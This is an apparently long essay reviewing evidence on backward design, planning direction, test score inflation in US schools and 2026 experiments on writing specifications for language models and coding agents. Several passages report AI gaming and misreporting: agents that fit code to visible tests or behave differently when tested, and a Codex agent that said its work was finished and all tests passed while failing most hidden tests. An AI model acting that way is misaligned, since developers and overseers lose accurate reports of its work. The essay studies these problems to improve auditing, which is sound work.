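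The list includes trials by Özyurt, Kan and Kıyıkcı (2021), in primary school science lessons, and by Aslam and colleagues (2024), in fifth-grade science in Pakistan. According to the list, pupils in both did better with backward design than with traditional teaching, but it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. It describes the Özyurt trial as "well-controlled", but the trial's title calls it quasi-experimental, which means that the researchers did not assign pupils to groups at random.

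The list does not describe any of its studies as a randomised trial. Its main review, by Uluçınar (2021), combines 12 qualitative studies. Such studies can describe what teachers and pupils thought of the method, but they can't estimate how much more pupils learned with it.

The reported problems are more useful than the praise, since supporters of backward design have little reason to exaggerate them. Uluçınar found that many teachers struggled to set goals and collect evidence. Teachers of English as a foreign language liked the method's coherence but had trouble writing realistic assessments and rubrics. Joshi concluded in a 2021 dissertation that teachers need extensive guidance to stop planning around activities.

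Most of these difficulties arise in stages 1 and 2 of backward design. Telling people to begin with the result and the evidence doesn't teach them how to state a result clearly or write a good test. Someone who writes vague requirements for an agent will probably still write vague ones even if they write the requirements first.

### Planning a task from the end

Psychologists have studied a narrower method called backward planning, in which the planner lists the steps of a task in reverse, starting with the last one before the goal. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) name Wiggins and McTighe among those who recommend the strategy, but participants in the paper's experiments never had to say what would count as evidence of success.

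Wiese and colleagues tested whether planning backwards would correct people's common error of expecting to finish tasks sooner than they do. In four experiments, they randomly assigned people to plan backwards, forwards, or without any instruction about direction. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
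| Getting ready for a date at 8 p.m. (imagined) | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing a 12-page paper in two weeks (imagined) | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| A real project of their own, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| A real project of their own, due within two weeks | 187 adults recruited online | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

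People who planned backward expected to finish closer to the deadline every time. Wiese and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.39 standard deviations. However, the table behind that figure repeats the numbers for the date in the column for the adults' projects, probably by mistake.

They compared predictions with actual completion times only for the adults, 125 of whom completed their projects and reported back. Backward planners in this group finished an average of 0.2 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.9 days for forward planners and 1.2 for people without a direction. Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more cautious predictions, but finishing earlier seems to have contributed about as much. Compared with everyone else, the backward planners predicted finishing about two-thirds of a day later and actually finished about three-quarters of a day earlier.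 Neither difference is statistically clear on its own, and the comparison leaves out the 62 people who had not finished or did not reply.

Better predictions of this kind would not help an agent much. The direction of planning had no consistent effect on how many hours people expected to work. Backward planners expected to finish later in all four experiments and to start clearly later in two. Wiese and colleagues think backward planners allowed more time for interruptions, competing demands and procrastination. Those delays come from a person's schedule.

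For specifications, it matters more whether backward planners thought of things that others missed. When planning for the date, they listed 12.9 steps on average, compared with 11.8 for forward planners and 11.4 for people given no direction, and they expected more obstacles. For the paper, they listed no more steps than the others but expected to find it harder to stick to the plan. For people's own projects, backward planning didn't reliably increase the number of steps or expected obstacles. The extra foresight was weakest for these real tasks. The format may be partly responsible, because people planned the imagined tasks on a timeline and the real ones in an empty text box.

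### Does complexity matter?

*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) reports a series of experiments on motivation and performance. One of them varied the complexity of the task, which Wiese and colleagues did not do.

*Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes two of the other studies. In one, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for an exam in their own course. In the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school arranged 15 activities to prepare for an imaginary interview at their dream company. In both, the backward planners said they would put in more effort, which they rated on a scale from 1 to 7.

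Park and colleagues also measured what students did. *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning* (Ünlü, 2024), a master's thesis that builds on their work, summarises these experiments. Students who planned a week of study backwards completed more of it. In another experiment, students planned for a real exam, and the backward planners scored significantly higher, although both groups had hoped for similar grades.

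To vary complexity, Park and colleagues had some students plan for a midterm and others for a final exam, which was harder to plan for. Among students planning for the final, those who planned backward felt clearer about the steps, expected more success and felt less pressed for time. They were also more motivated, but this difference was only marginally significant. Among students planning for the midterm, planning direction made no difference to motivation or clarity, and those who planned backward felt more pressed for time. The benefit therefore did depend on complexity, but the evidence is a single experiment comparing two kinds of exam.

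Later studies have had mixed results. Ünlü asked 104 people to do a deliberately complex task, putting 19 activities in order for an imaginary company event. Backward planners rated the difficulty of planning at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for forward planners, and found their plans no clearer than forward planners did. They did feel more confident and less rushed, mainly when the event was six months away rather than one. *Started from the future now we're here* (Boulton, 2019) reports three studies in which students planned towards an ideal future self. Planning backwards sometimes raised motivation for near futures but not for distant ones, and Boulton describes the findings as "relatively inconsistent".

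A detail from Park's experiments counts against applying any of this to agents. Hedgcock told an interviewer, in Peking University HSBC Business School's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School* (2018), that forward and backward planners made very similar plans. He concluded that the effects came from how people made a plan rather than the plan itself. The students carried out their own plans, so they kept whatever clarity or confidence they had gained. An agent gets only the written specification, so the order in which a person thought of its parts makes no difference to the agent unless it changes the wording.

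### When working backwards saves effort

*Humans adaptively deploy forward and backward prediction* (Sharp and Eldar, 2024) argues that neither direction should always be better, because the better one depends on how the possibilities branch.

Imagine a maze whose entrance leads to three corridors, each of which splits into three more. One of the nine end points is the exit. Someone who starts at the entrance may have to try all nine routes, and on average will try five. Someone who starts at the exit finds only one corridor back to a junction and only one from there to the entrance, so they can solve the maze in two steps. Sharp and Eldar call this kind of environment divergent because it has more possible futures than possible pasts.

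Working backwards wastes effort in a convergent environment, such as the same maze reversed, where nine entrances merge into three corridors and then into a single exit. A person at one of the entrances can reach the exit in two steps by walking forwards, but would have to try five entrances on average to find the right one by tracing back from the exit.

In the formal model, a forward planner stores what is likely to follow each present state (a "successor representation"), and a backward planner stores what is likely to have come before each future state (a "predecessor representation"). The strategy that needs fewer predictions takes less computation. Sharp and Eldar tested this in six experiments with 1,299 people. Participants learned over many trials which emojis tended to follow which others, then chose actions to reach a rewarded emoji. Their choices fitted backward prediction when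 the possibilities diverged and forward prediction when they converged.

The shortcut of working back from success favours common starting points over effective ones. *Why people predict backward or forward*, a companion article, calls this a base-rate bias. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's home page and 50 buy something, while 100 visit its sale page and 20 buy. Someone who works back from the purchases will see that 50 of the 70 buyers came through the home page, and may send new customers there, even though a visitor to the sale page is four times as likely to buy.

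The branching model gives some support to Park and colleagues' proposed explanation that options multiply as people plan forwards from the present. But it can't explain all their results. In the exam and interview experiments, everyone arranged the same 15 activities, so backward planners had no extra options to avoid.

In software, the model fits debugging better than writing a specification. Suppose a customer enters a valid 10% discount code and the receipt still shows the full £120. If only one line of code sets the total, working back from the receipt finds the fault quickly, while following the order forwards also leads through stock levels, loyalty points and emails. If a dozen places can change the total, following that one order forwards is easier because it shows which of them ran.

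When someone writes a specification, the possible pasts are all the programs that would produce the desired result, usually a great many. The writer hasn't learned what these are, whereas people in the emoji experiments had learned their possible pasts through practice. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect that starting from the result will speed up finding a good design. Writing the result first would have to be justified by some other benefit, such as exposing missing assumptions or making the finished program easier to check.

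### What a direct test would need

School trials measure what pupils learned, and planning experiments measure how people feel, what they predict and how well they carry out their own plans. Neither measures the quality of a document that somebody else has to follow, so the evidence applies to agents only indirectly. Planning backwards could help an agent only if it changed what the writer put in the specification, for example by adding a requirement or a test that would otherwise be missing. The extra steps in the plans for the date are a small sign that this can happen.

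A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask people to specify the same piece of software, randomly assigning half to start from the result and the evidence and half to start from a list of steps. They could then give every specification to the same agent and judge the programs with hidden tests written by someone who had not seen the specifications. Counting the requirements in each specification would show whether the order of planning had changed its content.

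The order in which a person thinks may change what goes into a specification, and the order in which an agent reads it may also matter, so the researchers would also have to separate these effects. They could isolate the effect on the person by putting all the finished documents into the same layout before the agent saw them, and the effect on the agent by giving agents identical content in different layouts. Neither comparison would cover the order in which the agent writes tests and code, which researchers have studied separately.

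## School test scores when teaching is aimed at the test

The researchers in the two Turkish trials wrote their own achievement tests, so nobody could tell how much of the gain would have appeared on a different test. American researchers have studied this problem for decades in schools where test results bring rewards or penalties.

Score inflation occurs when test scores rise by more than pupils' mastery of the subject. Researchers detect it by comparing gains on the test that carries consequences with gains on an audit test, which covers the same subject but carries few consequences and which nobody has prepared the pupils for. Audit tests are similar to the hidden tests used to check a coding agent's program.

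### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had changed tests and that they agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers call Test C. It then switched to Test B and published each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools, when teachers no longer had any reason to prepare pupils for it.

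| Year | Test | Were teachers preparing pupils for it? | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | It was new | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | No longer | 3.8 |

On this scale, 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade, and each tenth is about a month of schooling. By 1990 the district seemed to be six months ahead of the average on Test B, but it was close to the average on Test C. Test C's publisher had calculated its national averages seven years before Test B's, when they were easier to reach, and correcting for this lowers the district's Test C score from 3.8 to 3.7. Pupils had also scored 3.7 on Test B when it was new. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the district's pupils seem to have been about average each time they took an unfamiliar test, and most of the rise in between was probably specific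 to Test B.

Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave 136 pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. Their median maths score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official version, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain a gap of six months.

Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B in other formats, such as open-ended questions. These formats are harder for everyone, so the researchers used two other districts to measure how much harder. One had low-stakes testing, and the other had high-stakes testing but did not use Test B. After the researchers adjusted for the harder formats, pupils still scored lower on the new test than on Test B, by seven months in maths and three months in reading.

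The reading results were less consistent. In 1990 the median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B. But reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain to explain.

Richard Phelps objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that believers in score inflation rely heavily on this one study, whose district and tests are unidentified. This does make the study hard to check, but later researchers have found similar gaps in states that they name.

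### Texas and the average state

Most of the later studies use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit. NAEP is a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in each state. Schools have little reason to prepare for it, because it produces no scores for individual pupils or schools.

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and sometimes how much they were paid. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about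 as much as in the country as a whole. The gap between black and white pupils shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP.

Fourth-grade maths was an exception. Texas pupils' NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain, although their gains on the state test were larger.

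Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state's maths test tended to do well on the other maths test (a correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the schools' averages on the same two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02), even though their averages on the three additional tests agreed closely. One possible reason is that some schools prepared pupils much more than others, while pupils within each school received similar preparation and so kept their ranking. Klein and colleagues warn that the 20 schools were not a representative sample.

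Texas attracted attention because its gains were extraordinary, so its results are weak evidence about a typical state. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the change across the pandemic. The average gain was 0.060 standard deviations on the state tests and 0.014 on NAEP. The difference is small compared with the one in Texas, but it is about three-quarters of the states' reported gain. The difference may not all be inflation, because a state's test may cover material that its schools teach but NAEP leaves out.

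An inflated score can still be informative. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per grade and subject in each state, and about half of the variation in its two-year changes is due to error. In reardon and colleagues' model, the best prediction of a state's true NAEP gain from its own test is the average NAEP gain plus about a fifth of how far the state's own gain is above the average for state tests. A state whose scores rose by 0.16, which is 0.10 above average, gets a prediction of about 0.03. The typical error of these predictions is 0.032, compared with 0.044 for NAEP's own measurements. This method only works with enough past comparisons between state test and NAEP gains to estimate that fraction.

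### How teaching inflates scores

Apart from cheating, Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, distinguish two ways in which preparation inflates scores. They treat a test score ζ as a function of many elements of performance, π₁, π₂ and so on. The test weight of an element is the amount by which the score changes when performance on that element changes a little:

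λᵢ = ∂ζ / ∂πᵢ

Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the conclusion people want to draw from the score. Scores can become inflated when the two sets of weights differ.

Reallocation means moving time and effort to the elements with high test weights. Suppose algebra and statistics matter equally, but the test contains only algebra. The test weights are then 1 for algebra and 0 for statistics, while the inference weights are 0.5 each. If a teacher moves time from statistics to algebra, and pupils gain 20 points in algebra but lose 20 in statistics, the score rises by 20 while their overall mastery of maths stays the same. The gain in algebra is real, but it would be wrong to conclude from the score that the pupils have become better at maths overall.

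Coaching means focusing on details of the test that don't matter to the conclusion drawn from the score. For example, test questions about Pythagoras's theorem tend to use triangles with whole-number sides. Koretz and Béguin quote a guide to the Massachusetts test that advises pupils simply to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises these can answer the question without understanding the theorem, so even the score for that topic is misleading.

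Koretz and Béguin see such distortions as examples of Campbell's law. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote in 1979 that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it monitors. A testing programme can still do more good than harm despite some distortion.

Reallocation and coaching both require teachers to know roughly what will be on the next test. In Education Week (2008), Koretz argued that matching the test closely to the curriculum does not prevent score inflation. Even if every question covers material in the curriculum, scores will inflate if teachers neglect other important material. This poses a difficulty for backward design, which calls for alignment between goals, evidence and teaching. According to Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools*,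 Koretz has recommended loosening the alignment, partly to make tests less predictable.

### Putting the audit inside the test

Separate audit tests have practical drawbacks. NAEP covers only three grades and not every year, pupils may not take it seriously, and schools may exclude different pupils from it than from the state test. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose mixing audit items into the official test. A content audit item covers important material that the test usually omits. A style audit item covers a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way. For Pythagoras's theorem, a style audit item could use a triangle whose third side is not a whole number and allow a calculator. Pupils who have learned only the two common side ratios would be more likely to get it wrong.

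Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried this in New York's maths tests. Score inflation there was already well known. The average score on the state's eighth-grade test had risen nearly seven times as much in the test's first three years as the state's NAEP score rose over the four years spanning that period.

The researchers looked at pupils who had narrowly missed the "proficient" mark the year before, because schools had the most to gain from preparing them. Counting how many more pupils failed the audit items would not have been enough, because those items might have been harder for everyone. If preparation was inflating scores, the pupils who had narrowly missed the mark should do unusually well on ordinary items compared with audit items. They did in many of the trials, but not in others. In two of the three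 studies, each pupil saw at most six audit items, which limited what the researchers could detect. The trials suggest that audit items can work, but do not yet show which kinds work best.

### Popham's case and Wiggins's reply

Some specialists think the point of having a test is that teachers will teach towards it. Ho and Polikoff (2025) point out in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that Tyler and his colleagues had already recognised that tests focus the efforts of teachers and pupils. By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 states required pupils to pass minimum-competency tests, usually to graduate.

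W. James Popham, an American testing specialist, made the best-known case for this approach in *The Merits of Measurement-Driven Instruction* (1987). He argued that teachers will teach whatever an important test covers, so a state should choose a manageable number of worthwhile skills, describe them clearly, test them and help teachers teach them. The gains in Texas's fourth-grade maths partly fit his view, since pupils also improved on a test their teachers had not prepared them for.

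Whether Popham is right depends largely on what people want to conclude from the scores. If a state wants pupils to master ten skills, tests all ten thoroughly and makes no wider claim, moving teaching time to those skills serves its aim. But parents and politicians usually read a maths score as a measure of maths in general. The 1983 official report *A Nation at Risk* also complained that under minimum competency testing the minimum tended to become the maximum.

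Wiggins instead blamed poor tests. In his 1989 article *Teaching to the (Authentic) Test*, he argued that teachers should teach to the test if it requires the work they want pupils to be able to do, as the camp menu does. Many reformers shared his hope for better tests. According to the National Academies' *Improving America's Schools* (1996), the reform movement mainly emphasized developing innovative, less limited assessments.

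Kentucky put the idea into practice in the 1990s. Its test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), relied mainly on written answers and contained few multiple-choice questions. FairTest, a critic of standardised testing, had rated the programme among the best in the country, according to its *Kentucky's Assessment Program*. The state promised teachers money for better results.

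Kentucky's scores rose quickly, and Koretz and Barron (1998) examined whether the gains reflected real learning in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues list this study among those in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. They also cite a review by Ronald Hambleton and colleagues, who found that fourth-grade reading scores on Kentucky's test had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores had not risen. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills.

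Kentucky's pupils later made some real progress. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that their NAEP reading scores rose significantly between 1994 and 1998, and that the gain remained after a researcher accounted for pupils excluded from the test.

Vermont assessed pupils through portfolios of their work, which are closer still to what Wiggins wanted. Brian Stecher and Karen Mitchell studied the state's maths portfolios and found that teachers were "teaching to the rubric". Koretz and Béguin quote one of these teachers: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

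Wiggins's reply is therefore only partly right. A good task gives teachers something better to aim at, but scores on it can still inflate. Long tasks may be easier to predict than short ones, because a test has room for only a few of them and pupils often know the criteria in advance. Kentucky's results don't show whether scores on a multiple-choice test would have inflated more or less.

Wiggins's later advice fits the evidence better. In a 2002 Edutopia interview, *Grant Wiggins*, he described a state test as an audit and added, "You don't run your business for the audit." He wanted teachers to compare the test with projects and quizzes. In his post for Authentic Education, he also advised them to study the standards instead of last year's questions, and not to copy the test's format. On this view, pupils can work towards a rich task they know in advance, but teachers need other evidence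 to judge how far the learning extends beyond that task.

### Auditing an agent's program

In these studies, teachers respond to the test and pupils take it. A coding agent that can see the tests is in the teacher's position, because it changes a program that then has to pass them. If the visible tests for a shop's discount codes cover only percentage discounts, reallocation would mean getting those right and neglecting codes worth a fixed £5. If one of those tests uses a £120 order, coaching would mean writing code that recognises that order.

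A developer can use both kinds of audit item as hidden tests. For a content audit, the developer would test the £5 code. Failing only this test suggests that the agent neglected an untested requirement. For a style audit, the developer would test a percentage discount with less convenient numbers, such as 15% off £37.45, which should come to £31.83. Failing only this one suggests that the agent fitted the program too closely to the examples.

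However, the second order also requires rounding, so a program might fail only because the test is harder. Koretz and colleagues dealt with this problem in 1991 by trying their new formats in other districts. The equivalent here is to have the same agent write some programs without access to the visible tests, and check whether they do better on the hidden tests than programs it wrote with access.

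A test also works as an audit only while nobody is preparing for it. Test C, for example, became useful after teachers had stopped preparing pupils for it. If a developer tells the agent which hidden tests failed and asks for a fix, those tests are no longer hidden. The next check then needs new ones, and a fair number of them, because a handful can mislead by chance, as NAEP's small samples do.

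Some of the schools' difficulties matter less with agents. Students may put less effort into a test that has no consequences for them. Programs don't have this problem, although an agent could write one that behaves differently when it detects a test. Schools also have to take extra time for algebra from something else because the school day has a fixed length, whereas a developer can often let an agent work longer.

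The effects on pupils can also be harder to undo than the effects on a program. A child whose school drops statistics for a year may never catch up, but a developer who finds a neglected requirement can ask for a repair or start again.

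## Experiments on stating requirements before code is generated

Planning research left open whether a fuller specification gives a better program when someone else builds from it. Several experiments published in 2026 test this with language models by comparing programs built from more and less complete statements of the requirements. They do not compare people who plan backwards with people who plan forwards, so they provide more evidence about what a specification should include than about when to write it.

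### Three levels of specification

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people to write a short Python program with the help of ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024. All had taken courses in requirements engineering. Half wrote a function that suggests free times for a meeting, given the day's calendar. The other half wrote one that decides whether a set of requests can share limited resources. The task descriptions were deliberately incomplete. For example, the meeting function had to respect "typical working hours", but participants had to decide which hours those were.

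The researchers randomly divided the people on each task into three groups of 12, balanced for Python skill and experience with language models:

- The first group started prompting straight away.
- The second group first filled in a light template, with lines for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The third group first filled in a full template. It had lines for the goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements, constraints, invariants, prohibited behaviour, edge cases (such as a day with no events) and tie-breaking rules, which settle which of several valid answers to prefer.

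Every participant wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the program passed them. They then predicted how well it would do on the 33 hidden tests for each task.

| | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Share of hidden tests passed | 34.7% | 40.4% | 65.5% |
| Share that participants expected to pass | 57.5% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
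| Error in the prediction, in percentage points | +22.8 | +5.6 | −22.2 |

The light template reduced failures by 9% and the full one by 47%. Only one of the 72 programs passed every hidden test, and it came from the full-template group. In the group without a template, programs that had passed all of the participants' own tests failed about two-thirds of the hidden tests.

A simple comparison of the three groups' average failures leaves little doubt that they differ (p < 0.001), and the group a person was in accounts for 44% of the variation in failures. A second analysis, adjusted for the task, is less conclusive. In it, the full-template group had an estimated 0.48 times as many failures as the group without a template, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.93 (p = 0.029). Making many comparisons increases the risk of finding a difference by chance, and when Onagh and Nayebi corrected for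 this, p rose to 0.205, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The second analysis may be too cautious, because its statistical model puts no upper limit on failures, although nobody could fail more than 33 tests. The full template probably did help, but by an uncertain amount.

### The puzzle of the acceptance criteria

Onagh and Nayebi also recorded which elements each written specification contained and compared them with the test results. The odds of passing a hidden test were 2.80 times as high when a specification included functional requirements as when it did not, but only 0.37 times as high when it included acceptance criteria. This seems to count against backward design, because acceptance criteria are the usual way to write down evidence in stage 2.

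The presence of acceptance criteria probably just indicates that a person had the light template. The full template, as printed, has no line for acceptance criteria, and the light one has no line for functional requirements. The odds ratios are consistent with this explanation. An average program from the full-template group passed 21.62 tests and failed 11.38, so its odds of passing were 1.90. In the light-template group, the average was 13.33 passes and 19.67 failures, with odds of 0.68. The full-template odds are 2.80 times the light-template odds, which is the same as the odds ratio for functional requirements. The inverse, 0.36, is almost the same as the ratio for acceptance criteria.

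Onagh and Nayebi suggest that acceptance criteria appeared more often in harder specifications, rather than concluding that the criteria reduce correctness. But everyone on the same task worked from the same description, so the difference between templates is a simpler explanation. The ratios also cannot separate the effects of the other elements. Invariants and prohibited behaviour both have a ratio of 2.62 with the same 95% interval, as one would expect if the same people wrote both.

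In the experiment, a template with acceptance criteria but no invariants or edge cases was little better than no template on the first attempt. A criterion such as "Given an event from 10:00 to 11:00, when someone asks for a one-hour slot, then 11:00 is among the answers" leaves open what should happen at the end of the day, or when two events overlap. To find out whether such examples add anything to the full template, researchers would have to give one group the full template and another group the same template with a line for acceptance criteria.

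### Did the full template give away the test?

The hidden tests covered five kinds of failure, and most of them correspond to a line in the full template.

| Kind of failure | Line in the light template | Line in the full template | Tests failed: none | Light | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken invariant | None | Invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumption | Assumptions | None | 58% | 50% | 24% |
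| Omitted constraint | Constraints | Constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Edge case | None | Edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Tie-breaking | None | Tie-breaking rules | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The full template included headings for categories that the tests covered, such as edge cases, but not the tests themselves. Anyone who has to fill in a line marked "edge cases" will think of some. This probably accounts for part of the gain, but not all of it. The full-template group also did better on constraints, which had a line in both templates, and on unsupported assumptions, which had a line only in the light template.

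The hidden tests may also have failed some good programs. Onagh and Nayebi based them on the task descriptions and on "plausible domain rules". If a test assumes that the working day ends at 17:00, a program that allows meetings until 18:00 will fail it, even if the description permits both. The scores therefore partly measure whether participants made the same guesses as the researchers. In a real project, participants could have asked the calendar's intended users.

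Participants with the full template mentioned only about 60% of their specified elements in their prompts, and those with the light template about 45%. Filling in the template may therefore have helped partly by making people think harder, as Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge. They found no sign that the full-template group did better because it wrote more or longer prompts.

### Confidence, and a second attempt

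Writing a specification seems to have made people more wary without helping them tell a good program from a bad one. People without a template overestimated the share of tests they would pass by about 23 percentage points, while people with the full template underestimated it by 22. Onagh and Nayebi present this change in confidence as an improvement in judgement. Too little trust is usually the less harmful mistake, but the two groups with templates made almost the same predictions, 46% and 43%, although one group's programs were far better.

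Participants then received a new requirement. For instance, the meeting function could no longer suggest a start after 15:00 on a Friday. Eight of the 72 revised programs failed a test that they had passed before the change, with two in each of the first two groups and four in the full-template group. That is too few to show whether a specification makes changes safer.

The second round also makes light templates look better. Onagh and Nayebi report that average performance on a five-point scale rose between rounds from 2.55 to 3.96 with a light template, from 3.71 to 4.13 with a full template, and from 2.13 to 2.33 without a template. If these figures are right, the light-template group had almost caught up with the full-template group. A second attempt alone can't explain this, because the group without a template had one too and barely improved. People who began with a light specification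 may have filled its gaps when they had to update it.

### A fixed list of rules

Participants in that experiment wrote their own specifications, whereas *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a single 267-word statement of constraints, written by Dhuri, on every task. In September 2026, five models from different companies each attempted 50 small programming tasks involving money, dates and times, repeated requests, or access to accounts. Each model did every task once from the description alone and once with the statement placed before the description. The models gave each answer in a single response and could not run their code.

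One rule is that programs must store money as exact decimals or whole cents, because computers' usual number format cannot represent an amount such as 0.10 exactly. Another is that any operation somebody might repeat must be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. For example, if a payment company sends the same notice twice, the shop's program should record only one payment. Under this rule, the program must require each request to include an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise repeats.

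Dhuri scored the programs with nine automatic checkers, each for one kind of defect. With the rules, defects per task fell by between 0.16 and 0.70, depending on the model, and the total fell from 148 to 23. Defects in handling money fell from 66 to 8, and those in handling repeated requests fell from 32 to 2. The program written with the rules had fewer defects in 95 of the 250 pairs, more in 5, and the same number in 150.

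The checkers test for what the rules require. Dhuri replies that this is the point of the experiment, since he claims only that stating these constraints changes the code. That is a fair defence of a narrow claim, but a wider one would need something like the audit tests in American schools. Bandit, a security scanner whose makers had never seen the rules, is a partial equivalent. Its count of medium and serious problems fell by 79%, from 53 to 11, compared with 84% on the nine checkers. The drops are similar, unlike the changes in scores on Kentucky's state test and its audit, but Bandit's rules overlap with some of the checkers.

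More seriously, Dhuri did not measure whether the programs did their jobs. A program can avoid a defect in its refund calculation by leaving the calculation out. Dhuri also wrote the book that introduced the rules, and discloses this. To limit any bias, Dhuri published the hypotheses and method of analysis beforehand, allowed no second attempts, and released all 500 programs. A later check found that 16 programs had been cut off in transmission, so the checkers could hardly have found defects in them. Of these, 14 had been written with the rules. Excluding the pairs that contained these programs did not change the conclusions.

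The experiment had no control group that received 267 words of neutral text or an instruction to think first, so some of the benefit might come from extra deliberation. Two of the tasks suggest that the content of the rules mattered. Their descriptions already drew attention to time zones, and no model made any of the errors the experiment checked for on either task, with or without the rules. The rules seem to have helped where the description left something out.

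### The same rules in the hands of agents

Dhuri (2026) soon tested almost the same rules on coding agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, this time measuring correctness. In October 2026, four agents worked on up to 20 small projects, in three steps each. Some copies of the projects contained a 278-word file of rules, some a neutral file of similar length, and some no file.

The earlier benefit disappeared. The checkers raised 31 alarms, and Dhuri, who read the code without knowing which version it came from, judged all of them false. None of the agents had made any of the errors being checked for, so the rules had no errors to prevent. Newer models and the ability to run and correct the code may both have contributed. The task descriptions were also more precise than before, specifying details such as amounts with two decimal places and times in a standard zone.

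The rules did harm one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-6.1 Sol. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The average score fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, and most of that drop came from Codex. Codex had applied the rule about idempotency keys to requests for which the task did not mention a key, so its programs rejected the hidden tests' requests, which had none.

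Codex had some grounds for this. The file told agents to settle ambiguities by choosing the strictest reading, but also to do exactly what each task asked. Dhuri had not noticed that the two instructions could conflict. The hidden tests follow Dhuri's reading, so they may have failed programs that another customer would have accepted. Codex passed every test with the neutral file, so the content of the rules caused the failures, not the extra text.

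In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that it had finished and that all tests passed, but its program was failing more than half of the hidden tests. The tests that passed were ones Codex had written for its own interpretation. The 11 steps come from only four projects, because later steps inherited the first mistake, so they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

A rule written in advance for every task is a requirement nobody has checked against the task at hand. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it adds to the specification (S) without anyone going back to the requirements (R). Dhuri might have found the conflict before the agents started work by asking whether a good program could break the rule.

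### General instructions and fuller task descriptions

Files of standing instructions for coding agents are common, and are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Most describe a project's layout, tools and conventions rather than the properties a finished program must have. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested whether these files help. It ran four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones.

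Instruction files written by a model lowered the share of tasks solved by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Only the second set had files written by the projects' developers, and these raised the share by 2.4 points. None of these differences is statistically clear. The model-written files also increased costs by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

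The instructions in the files changed how the agents worked, but did not reliably help them solve more tasks. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing Python projects, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project when they had a file.

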